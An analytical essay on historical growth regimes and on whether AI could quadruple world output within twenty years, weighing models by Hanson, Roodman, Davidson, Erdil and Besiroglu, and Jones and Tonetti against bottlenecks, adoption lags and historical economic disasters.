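The number of regimes also depends on how a regime is defined. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. He found that its yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which would make three changes in under four centuries. For his foraging regime, Hanson assumes steady growth between population estimates of about 10,000 two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he accepts that the data for the foraging and early farming eras are poor.

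His models have had mixed success with data they were not fitted to. Using figures up to 1900, the four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold in the series he used. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. Since 2000, both have overestimated growth. Doubling every 15 years would have multiplied output by 3.2 between 2000 and 2025, but output grew by a factor of about 2.4. The preferred model implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, and actual growth around then averaged about 3%. De Long's allowance for new goods explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

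Hanson's forecasts for the next regime have also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a 1998 post to a mailing list, Hanson expected it within about fifty years, with output doubling every one month to four years. By 2000 he expected it within a century, with output doubling about every two weeks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but notes in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for regimes to follow a pattern.

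### Garfinkel's case against smooth acceleration

The strongest evidence for jumps is that the evidence for a smooth rise is weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He concluded that growth certainly rose around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend.

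Garfinkel's main complaint is about the data. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He then fitted a law of the same form as Roodman's to the standard population figures. With data up to 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, where 0 means steady growth. B was clearly above 0 only when he added data from around 1750 onwards. Giving longer intervals more weight produced a positive B much earlier, but that result depended mostly on one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning.

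Fitting the law to all of history doesn't settle whether growth rose gradually or in jumps, because a single jump can look like gradual acceleration. If population had been flat until 1700 and then grown by 2% a year, the estimated B would still be positive.

Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon studies. Archaeologists date charcoal, human remains and other deposits from a region and use the number from each period as a rough measure of the region's population. Most of the graphs show a short, very large rise followed by flat or falling numbers, and the researchers often link the rise to the start of intensive farming in the region. This looks more like separate regional jumps than a steady worldwide acceleration. But Garfinkel relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for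 this purpose.

For the industrial revolution, Garfinkel relies more on economic historians, most of whom treat it as a break. It began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, had almost no technological progress. That is hard to explain if more people produce more ideas. The historian Robert Allen argues that a trade boom raised British wages, and cheap coal made it profitable to replace expensive workers with machines. Garfinkel adds that societies relying on plants and animals for nearly all their energy may have faced a limit on growth, which fossil fuels removed.

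Garfinkel's argument also weakens Hanson's forecast. He thinks the most likely alternative to smooth acceleration is irregular growth within each era, up to some rough maximum, rather than a series of neat exponential curves. Such a history would give little basis for calculating how fast output would grow in the next era.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours the view that growth accelerated continuously, agreed in the comments on Garfinkel's post that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes evidence against acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than the accelerating law predicts. He also objected that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters, yet it still fits badly after 1500, where the data are best.

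Christiano's best argument that growth accelerated before industry compares population growth before and after the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same pace would have produced a rise of about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates give a rise of less than sixtyfold, so growth must have sped up. However, he concedes that an error in the population estimate for the year 1 could undo this argument. If population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same method gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier 10,000 years, which is not far from the usual estimates.

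In the same discussion, Roodman also pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, although any B above 0 is enough for growth to keep accelerating. Garfinkel agreed that testing whether B is above 0 was more important. His range for B of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out proportional growth before 1700, but is consistent with both steady growth and moderate acceleration.

Roodman's other point is that a history of jumps doesn't make another jump less likely. He accepts that growth may have risen in episodes, partly because the industrial revolution was unexpected under his own smooth model. But Hanson's model, which consists entirely of jumps, forecasts an even more sudden acceleration than Roodman's. Garfinkel largely agreed, saying that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%. That figure has no time limit, so we can't infer much from it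 about the next twenty years. Roodman put significant weight on the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

### Years or doublings?

We can estimate the chance of a regime change in the next twenty years by dividing the number of past changes by the time in which they could have happened. The result depends on whether we measure that time in years or in doublings of output. Twenty years was about a fortieth of a doubling in the farming era but is almost a whole doubling today, so counting in doublings gives recent decades far more weight than counting in years.

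The next table counts the changes to farming and to industry. Output has doubled about 27 times in two million years by Hanson's figures, extended to 2025, and about 16 times since 10,000 BCE by Roodman's data. The last column assumes that output will grow by 0.93 of a doubling in the next twenty years, as it did in the last twenty.

| Way of counting | Changes | Time available | Chance in the next twenty years |
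|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 2 million BCE | 2 | 100,000 twenty-year periods | 0.002% |
| Years since 10,000 BCE | 2 | 600 twenty-year periods | 0.3% |
| Years since 1700 | 1 | 16 twenty-year periods | 6% |
| Doublings since 2 million BCE | 2 | 27 doublings | 7% |
| Doublings since 10,000 BCE | 2 | 16 doublings | 12% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about 6,000, partly because of their starting dates. Both 10,000 BCE and 1700 fall shortly before a change of regime, and starting a count just before an event makes the event look more common. Leaving out the change to farming cuts the 12% to 6%.

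Using years to estimate how often jumps come is hard to defend. Foraging lasted about two million years and farming less than seven thousand. If jumps came at a constant rate per year, the chance that the second era would be at most a three-hundredth as long as the first would be about 1 in 300. Measured in doublings of output, the two eras were nearly the same length. A plausible reason is that a larger economy has more people trying new things, and some methods of production may not work until the economy reaches a certain size.

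A chance of about 7% per doubling is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it is very imprecise. Two events in 27 doublings are compatible, at the 90% level, with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 23%. The recent slowdown does little to narrow this range. Output has doubled nearly three times since 1970 without a new growth regime, but with a 7% chance per doubling, that would happen about 80% of the time.

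Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists past doublings of world output. The latest took about twenty years, so to estimate the chance of a fourfold rise in the next twenty, we can count how often output quadrupled in no more time than its previous doubling had taken. This happened after five of the eight doublings between the years 1 and 1975. Output doubled between 1900 and 1940, for example, and then quadrupled in the next 35 years. The count suggests a chance of about 60%, but the five cases all belong to one long acceleration, and output didn't quadruple that quickly after either of the last two doublings on the list. The count mainly shows how much a forecast depends on whether that acceleration is still going.

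### How fast did past transitions happen?

A new growth regime could begin within twenty years without output quadrupling in that time. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) gives rough growth rates for population and consumption per person at four dates. Adding the two rates at each date implies total growth of 0.4% a year in 1750, 1.3% in 1825, 2.2% in 1905 and 3.4% in 1995. The 1750 figure comes from only two countries. Even so, the rise clearly took generations. The growth rate doubled about every 80 years on average, and about every 44 years in the fastest stretch, 1750–1825.

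The following table starts from growth of 3% and shows what happens over twenty years if the growth rate begins rising at once.

| Time for the growth rate to double | Growth after twenty years | Twenty-year multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years (industrial revolution, average) | 3.6% | 1.9 |
| 44 years (industrial revolution, fastest stretch) | 4.1% | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 6% | 2.3 |
| 9 years | 15% | 4.1 |
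| 5 years | 60% | 25 |

World output would multiply about 1.8-fold over twenty years without any acceleration in growth, and a second industrial revolution at the pace of the first would barely change that figure. For output to quadruple in twenty years, the growth rate would have to double about every nine years, roughly five times as fast as in 1750–1825. If the acceleration began only after ten years, the growth rate would have to double about every three years.

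Hanson expects a much faster change because he measures each transition against the doubling time of the economy before it. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he notes that the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries, each much less than the time the old economy took to double. Output now doubles in about twenty years, so a comparable change would take only a few years. He calculates that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to the old doubling time, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign of change.

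No historical case shows which measure of speed is right for an economy already growing at 3%. A richer economy can build and invest faster than an eighteenth-century one. But people still need time to train and reorganise their work, and Hanson himself argued in his 1998 essay that the world takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. He also warned that slowly improving inputs would limit the gains from quickly improving ones.

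The starting size of the new economy also matters. Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that a spectacular advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. Suppose a new sector grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 3%. Over twenty years, world output rises by a factor of 3.7 if the sector starts at 1% of the total, but only doubles if it starts at 0.1%.

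The chance that a new regime produces a fourfold rise is therefore lower than the chance that one begins. If a new regime has a 7% chance of beginning in the next twenty years, and a 50% chance of then being early and fast enough, the chance of a fourfold rise by this route is about 3.5%. The size of past twenty-year multiples implies a lower chance, between 0.2% and 1.2%. If new regimes build up as slowly in calendar time as industry did, the chance of a fourfold rise by this route is close to zero.

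## How could AI raise world growth above its historical range, and what could prevent it?

World output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, more than twice as fast as it grows now. AI could bring growth that fast if it did most of the work that people do, because investment could then add workers as it now adds machines. But a few essential tasks that AI does badly could limit growth, as could regulation, slow adoption, or shortages of power and chips. Economic models of these effects give growth rates from barely above today's to more than 30% a year.

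### How growth stopped feeding on population

Davidson attributes past acceleration to a feedback loop in which more output led to more people, more people to more ideas, and more ideas to more output. The loop worked because labour was accumulable, meaning that a rise in output increased the supply of labour. Capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) is still accumulable, because firms reinvest part of what they earn. Labour in the richest countries stopped being accumulable when birth rates fell in the late nineteenth century. Since then, better techniques have made people there richer without increasing the population.

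A simple production function shows why this matters:

output = A × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

Here A is the level of technology. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses these exponents, which are close to the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23), because there are no extra workers to run the extra machines.

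Technology also depends on investment, through research, but ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take from US data an exponent of about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises A by 25%. Suppose an economy doubles its machines and its research but has the same number of workers. Output rises to

2^0.3 × 2^0.32 = 1.54

times its original level. That isn't enough to pay for twice the original machines and research. If the economy spends a fixed share of output on them, they fall back to 1.54 times their original level, output falls to 1.31 times, and the boost fades away.

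Now suppose AI can do the workers' jobs, so that investment doubles labour as well. Output rises to

2^0.3 × 2^0.7 × 2^0.32 = 2.5

times its original level. The economy can then afford 2.5 times its original machines, AI workers and research, which raise output to 3.3 times the original, and the next round takes it to 4.9 times. Each round multiplies output by more than the last. Growth accelerates whenever the exponents of the accumulable inputs in the production function add up to more than 0.68, since 0.68 and 0.32 make 1. Capital alone has 0.3, while capital and AI labour together have 1.

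Davidson argues that AI systems take the place of children in the old feedback loop. The argument also allows for ideas getting harder to find, a common objection.

### Growth without new ideas

Output could grow quickly even without technological progress if AI workers were cheap enough. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate", meaning that machines help produce more machines and the number of people no longer limits how many machines the economy can use.

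Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how growth would depend on the cost of AI workers. A common estimate of the human brain's computing power is 10^15 operations a second, and in 2023 hardware that fast cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year, if AI software used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. In their model, a tenfold rise in the cost of an AI worker cuts growth about fivefold. If the brain's computing power is 10^16 operations a second, the high end of the estimates they use, growth would be about 6% a year, just short of the rate needed to quadruple output in twenty years.

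Both growth rates leave out depreciation. If chips and machines lost 30% of their value every year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output to grow by 30%. The estimate also leaves out the robots AI would need to do physical work. On the other hand, the price of computing hardware was halving about every two and a half years, and the price of using AI models has fallen much faster. A study by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, whose abstract appears in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*, puts that fall at roughly a thousandfold. But a cheap model doesn't necessarily make it cheap to replace a worker, whose job may include many things the model can't do.

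### How likely is explosive growth?

Davidson got his estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes growth of 30% a year. He thought it less likely than not that a bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but said he had spent very little time on that question.

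Davidson was more doubtful about the near term. William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of an acceleration in US economic data and found none. In 2021, Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years.

In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that AI will both automate most work and cause explosive growth this century, but in their discussion, the even odds of explosive growth assume near-complete automation. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks.

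They reach this figure after weighing nine objections. They think five are each "unlikely" to block explosive growth: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to deploy, and flaws in the statistics. They think the other four are each "very unlikely" to do so: research becoming harder, a preference for human service, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and the limits of physics. The combined risk could still be large. If each of the first five had a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the other four had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none would block it would be 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be correlated, since AI good enough to get round one bottleneck would probably get round others, which would make that chance higher.

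These probabilities are for growth of 30% a year, and some of the objections are much weaker against a fourfold rise in output over twenty years. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if full automation raised output 10,000-fold but took eighty years, growth would never become explosive. Spread evenly, however, that rise is 12% a year, or tenfold every twenty years. They also concede that unreliable AI could block explosive growth if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and other tasks were poor substitutes for them, but their table shows output still rising eightfold in that case.

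### Weak links

The most developed case for slower growth starts from tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve", in the words of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect.

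Economists measure how badly weak links hold back output with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of one task make output unlimited. If it is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

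(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Their best-known example is software, which is about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the multiple is 1/0.98, or 1.02, so unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. With σ at 0.3, the value in their main model, the gain is 0.9%.

They then suppose that machines become infinitely productive at half of all paid work, roughly everything that someone could do remotely at a computer. That work accounts for a third of GDP, and with σ at 0.3 the formula gives a gain of 19% (they put it at 18%). According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Charles Jones's argument has the same 19% gain from replacing half of all inputs, which is what the formula gives if σ is 0.2.

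These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves displaced workers idle. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of production function but let freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. The exponent then becomes 1/(1 − σ), and the gains are much larger.

| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3, nothing else changes | σ = 0.3, freed resources move | σ = 0.5, nothing else changes | σ = 0.5, freed resources move |
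|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

With σ at 0.3, AI would have to automate 96% of the economy to quadruple output if displaced workers stayed idle, but only 62% if they all moved to other tasks and did them as well as the people already there. The required share is probably somewhere between the two, because workers can retrain but need time to do it. An accountant can't rewire a house right away, but could learn to within a few years. The largest multiples in the table are also unrealistic, because they assume infinitely productive machines. If AI raised the resources going into every task tenfold, output would rise only tenfold, even with full automation.

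### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

The software example describes a single change with a fixed list of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti model growth over time, with firms automating each task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and automation speeds up the search for more ideas. This feedback accelerates growth, but the tasks that people still do slow it.

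Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to US history. Because no record exists of which tasks machines took over and when, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, and that productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87% lower if automation had stopped that year.

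They call this measurement heroic, and their results depend on it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1 points. The figures also change between drafts. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of the two economists' February 2026 seminar, puts the gap at 5 points. The economists warn in their March draft that the numbers may change again.

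In the baseline simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth in US income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The model assumes that population grows by 1% a year, so total output rises by a factor of about 1.9 in the first twenty years.

The fastest simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Income per person grows by 4.2% a year in 2020, more than 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. From 2020 to 2040, income per person grows to about 3.6 times its starting level and total output to about 4.4 times.

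In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026) calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long trend of computer chips getting rapidly more powerful. By then the model's growth rates for the same three dates had risen to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%, enough to multiply total output by about 5.8. Even a model that emphasises weak links therefore has a scenario in which output more than quadruples in twenty years. However, the scenario covers only the United States and starts from growth at about twice the country's actual rate.

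Whether growth eventually explodes in this model depends mainly on the automation rate, the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

In the formula Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%, 0.5% is how fast people get better at their tasks, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), and 3% is the growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1. The baseline automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ just below 1, and raising it to 1.8% would push Φ just above 1. A rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, gives a Φ of about 2.

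Such a small change would hardly affect the next twenty years, though it would alter the distant future. In the baseline, growth eventually settles at 19% a year but is still below 3% late this century. Jones and Tonetti also varied whether people would keep some tasks for ever, and the paths were indistinguishable for 75 years. For a forecast to the 2040s, the pace of automation matters far more than whether AI will one day do every task.

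### Is the model too pessimistic?

Most of the replies concern that pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, whereas Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and thinks the model would give the same result with inputs changed to match the earlier date. The elasticity of substitution, which is only 0.2 in the later version that Bayesian Investor discusses, would hardly matter once humans were no longer the weak links.

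The argument for faster growth rests on recent AI progress. Bayesian Investor says that AI passed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which Bayesian Investor considers too early to show the effect. Benchmarks show AI completing increasingly long cognitive tasks. Extending that trend to care work or electrical repairs is more speculative, because a robot also needs hardware that someone has to design, build and maintain.

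Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out much of what is distinctive about AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines in the same pattern, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. It doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development. It has no digital workers that companies could invest in multiplying, and it doesn't let people and machines share a task. Correcting any of these omissions would probably speed up growth, but Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

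The value of σ is also in dispute. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their model, where σ measures how easily one task replaces another. Erdil and Besiroglu cite higher estimates, from 0.45 to 0.87, for how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. Those estimates also include the replacement of workers by machines within a task, which the model treats separately, so they don't show that 0.3 is too low.

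*Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another recent model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The best evidence for weak links is the history of computing. Jones notes that we have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. Information technology's share of US output has been only about 3% to 4.5% since 1985, because falling prices offset its wider use. We would expect this if computing were one essential task among many. This history is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all of those tasks, which no earlier technology could.

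### Energy, chips and construction

Replacing human labour would not remove physical limits, but the ultimate limits are far away. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. A fourfold rise in output would come nowhere near either limit. The harder problem is how fast people or robots can build power stations, chip factories and everything else.

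If output needed as much energy per dollar as it does now, energy supply would have to quadruple too, growing by 7.2% a year for twenty years. If efficiency improved by 2% a year, supply would still have to grow by about 5% a year.

Chips are another constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers, each with the computing power of a human brain. The US labour force is larger, at 165 million people. A billion such AI workers would have cost $15 trillion at the time. Spread over ten years, that is a little over 1% of today's world output per year at market exchange rates. Robots would cost much more. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, so a billion of them would cost $100 trillion, close to a year of world output. Mass production would lower the price, but nobody knows by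 how much.

The whole capital stock would also have to grow. Jones and Tonetti assume that an economy has capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5% of it to wear and tear every year. For capital to keep up with output,

share of output invested = 2.5 × (growth rate + 5%)

By this calculation, the world would have to invest 20% of its output to grow 3% a year, about 30% to grow 7.2% and 88% to grow 30%. Several Asian economies have invested 30% or more, so quadrupling output over twenty years (7.2% a year) would not require machines that produce far more per dollar of capital than today's do. Explosive growth would require such machines, because no society could invest 88% of its output.

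Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the farming era, or 1.5 powers of ten, and has met one major bottleneck, the end of rapid population growth. From this, a version of Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. They think the true chance is lower. For the rise from 3% to 7.2%, the same rule gives about a 20% chance. One past bottleneck is very little evidence, but it makes sense that a smaller acceleration would meet fewer obstacles.

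### Regulation, adoption and spread between countries

Governments could slow AI down by restricting the largest training runs, requiring human supervision of AI in courtrooms or hospitals, or limiting the data that companies may train on. A supervision requirement would make the human supervisor a weak link in the process. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because AI would offer enormous economic and military advantages and training a given system takes less and less computing. They expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

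Erdil and Besiroglu compare regulating AI with Britain's attempt to keep the industrial revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but probably won't prevent explosive growth this century. However, a ten-year delay could be enough to keep world output from quadrupling within a twenty-year forecast period.

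Companies could be slow to adopt AI even without new rules. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about fifty years to transform the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 US defence agency race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but expects this to take thirty years rather than five.

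Erdil and Besiroglu think thirty to forty years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. They add that if AI took over tasks at a steady pace, most of the extra growth would come near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared. A twenty-year period could therefore include half of the automation but much less than half of the extra growth.

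AI would also spread unevenly between countries. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task only when a machine costs less than the worker, so a robot that is worth buying at American wages may not be at a tenth of those wages. Davidson suggests that explosive growth might need only one country to remove the obstacles to it. World output could quadruple that way, but the leading country would have to grow very fast. The next table shows the growth rates the leaders would need for twenty years if everyone else grew by 3% a year.

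| Leaders' share of world output at the start | Growth the leaders need | Leaders' twenty-year multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (roughly the United States, at PPP) | 15.0% a year | 16 |
| 25% | 12.5% a year | 11 |
| 50% | 9.5% a year | 6 |
| 100% | 7.2% a year | 4 |

Even if the United States grew at 13% a year for twenty years, as the United Arab Emirates did in the fastest of the national cases, it would not quadruple world output alone. If half of the world grew at 9.5% a year, it would match Japan's best twenty years. Trade in cheap machines and designs from the leading countries would raise growth elsewhere, as Western technology did in East Asia.

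### How late could the acceleration start?

Every year of ordinary growth raises the growth rate required in the remaining years. If growth stays at 3% for ten years, output rises by a factor of 1.34. To quadruple over the twenty years, it must then rise by a factor of 4/1.34, or 2.98, in the next ten. The tenth root of 2.98 is 1.115, so growth would have to average 11.5% a year. The last column of the table uses the investment formula above.

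| Years of 3% growth first | Growth needed for the rest of the twenty years | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 30% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 34% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 41% |
| 15 | 21% | 64% |
| 17 | 34% | 98% |

A delay of five years makes little difference. With a ten-year delay, the whole world would have to grow faster than South Korea did at its peak and invest about two fifths of its output. With a fifteen-year delay, it would need a growth rate that no large economy has ever sustained, and an investment share plausible only if AI makes capital much more productive.

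The table also assumes that growth jumps to its new rate immediately, which raises the twenty-year totals. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, growth takes twenty years to climb from about 4% to 10%. If that path began today and applied to the whole world, output would rise by a factor of about 4.4 over twenty years. If it began after five years of 3% growth, the factor over the same twenty years would be about 3.1, and after ten years about 2.5. The faster path in Jones's May slides would reach only about 3.7 after a five-year delay.

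The date when AI starts to raise growth therefore matters more than the date when it becomes able to replace most workers. Suppose AI can replace most workers in 2033, but companies need seven years to build the hardware and reorganise their work. For world output to quadruple by 2046, growth would then have to average about 15% a year from 2040 to 2046. Even if AI quadruples output within twenty years of its arrival, it could easily fail to do so within twenty years from now.

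### What output figures show so far

As of late 2026, world growth has stayed in its usual range, at a little over 3% a year, and advanced economies have grown more slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, which starts in 2020, US income per person is growing by about 5% a year by 2026. Actual US growth is below that rate, so if the United States does follow the simulated path, it will be later than in the simulation.

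The boom in AI investment has helped sustain growth, but it isn't evidence that AI makes workers more productive. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. AI's effect on productivity would appear later, as more output from the same workers and equipment.

A small effect of that kind can't be detected in world totals. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of what AI will add to yearly productivity growth over the next decade: Acemoglu's, which is very low, and one of 0.7 percentage points from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. World growth often changes by several tenths of a point from one year to the next because of energy prices, trade and interest rates, so either effect could go unnoticed. Even adding the larger estimate to growth of 3% would only raise the twenty-year multiple from 1.8 to about 2.1.

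Official statistics could also miss some of AI's benefits, but past omissions were small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised annual US growth by 0.03 percentage points between 1995 and 2014. Other studies find somewhat larger effects, in the tenths of a percentage point. The omissions could grow if AI makes services free that people used to buy. But for true growth to be 7.2% when reported growth is 3%, statisticians would have to miss more than half of all growth every year.

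## What could halve world output?

No known shock has halved world output over twenty years. The Great Depression cut it by 14.5%. A single disaster would have to destroy about 71% of output to leave it halved after twenty years of otherwise normal growth. That would require the death of most of humanity, or a breakdown in production far worse than any war has caused. AI could make such a disaster more likely, but it could also do people great harm without lowering output.

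### The worst global shocks

The World Bank's *How deep will the COVID-19 recession be?* (2020) counts fourteen global recessions since 1870, defined as falls in world output per person. The three deepest before 2020 were in 1914, 1930–32 and 1945–46. *Pandemic drives broadest economic collapse in 150 years* (Scott, 2020) gives the Bank's figures for the last two.

| Shock | Fall in world output | Twenty years around it | Multiple |
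|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression, 1930–32 | 14.5% | 1920–40 | 1.68 |
| End of the Second World War, 1945–46 | 13.8% | 1940–60 | 1.86 |
| Pandemic, 2020 | 2.7% | 2005–25 | 1.9 |

The 2020 figure is the IMF's. In June of that year the World Bank had expected a fall of 5.2%.

Output grew over all three periods because the falls were short. Five Great Depressions in a row, followed by five years of 3% growth, would still leave output at 53% of its starting level. The world wars also affected countries very differently. US output rose strongly during the Second World War, while Germany's and Japan's collapsed. World population also kept growing. The World Bank attributes the sharp drop in 1946 to the return to a peacetime economy, so part of the fall in 1945–46 was not a disaster.

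The Black Death was much deadlier. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, estimate that it killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. The plague left buildings, tools and land untouched, so each survivor had more to work with. Even so, output per person fell at first, by 6% in England, 3.3% in Spain and 1.5% in northern Italy, because crops went unharvested and trade broke down. England lost around 55% of its people, so its total output probably fell by more than half.

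World output fell by much less. If Europe produced a fifth of it, a 40% fall there would have lowered the total by 8%. The loss may have been larger, because the plague also struck the Middle East and Asia, where nobody can estimate how many people died.

Losses from mass death also last longer than losses from a depression. Idle factories and workers can return to production within a few years, but a population takes generations to regrow. *Pandemics, Places, and Populations*, by Koyama, Jedwab and Johnson, finds that cities took up to two centuries on average to regain their pre-plague populations.

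### Barro and Ursúa's economic disasters

The most thorough study of severe slumps, *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008), looks at individual countries. It defines an economic disaster as a peak-to-trough fall of at least 10% in a country's output or consumption per person. It found 152 such falls in output among 36 countries with yearly output data from before 1914.

Barro and Ursúa's update, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), covers 40 countries and 183 disasters. The average disaster lowered output per person by 21% and lasted 3.6 years. A country had a 3.7% chance of entering a disaster in any given year, which implies a roughly even chance of at least one over twenty years.

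Falls of half or more are much rarer. The two papers list ten, all connected with the world wars or the Russian revolution and civil war. Germany's was the worst, at 74%, followed by Greece and Taiwan (66% each), Russia (62%), Austria (59%), the Philippines (57%), Indonesia (54%), the Netherlands (52%), and Japan and China (50% each).

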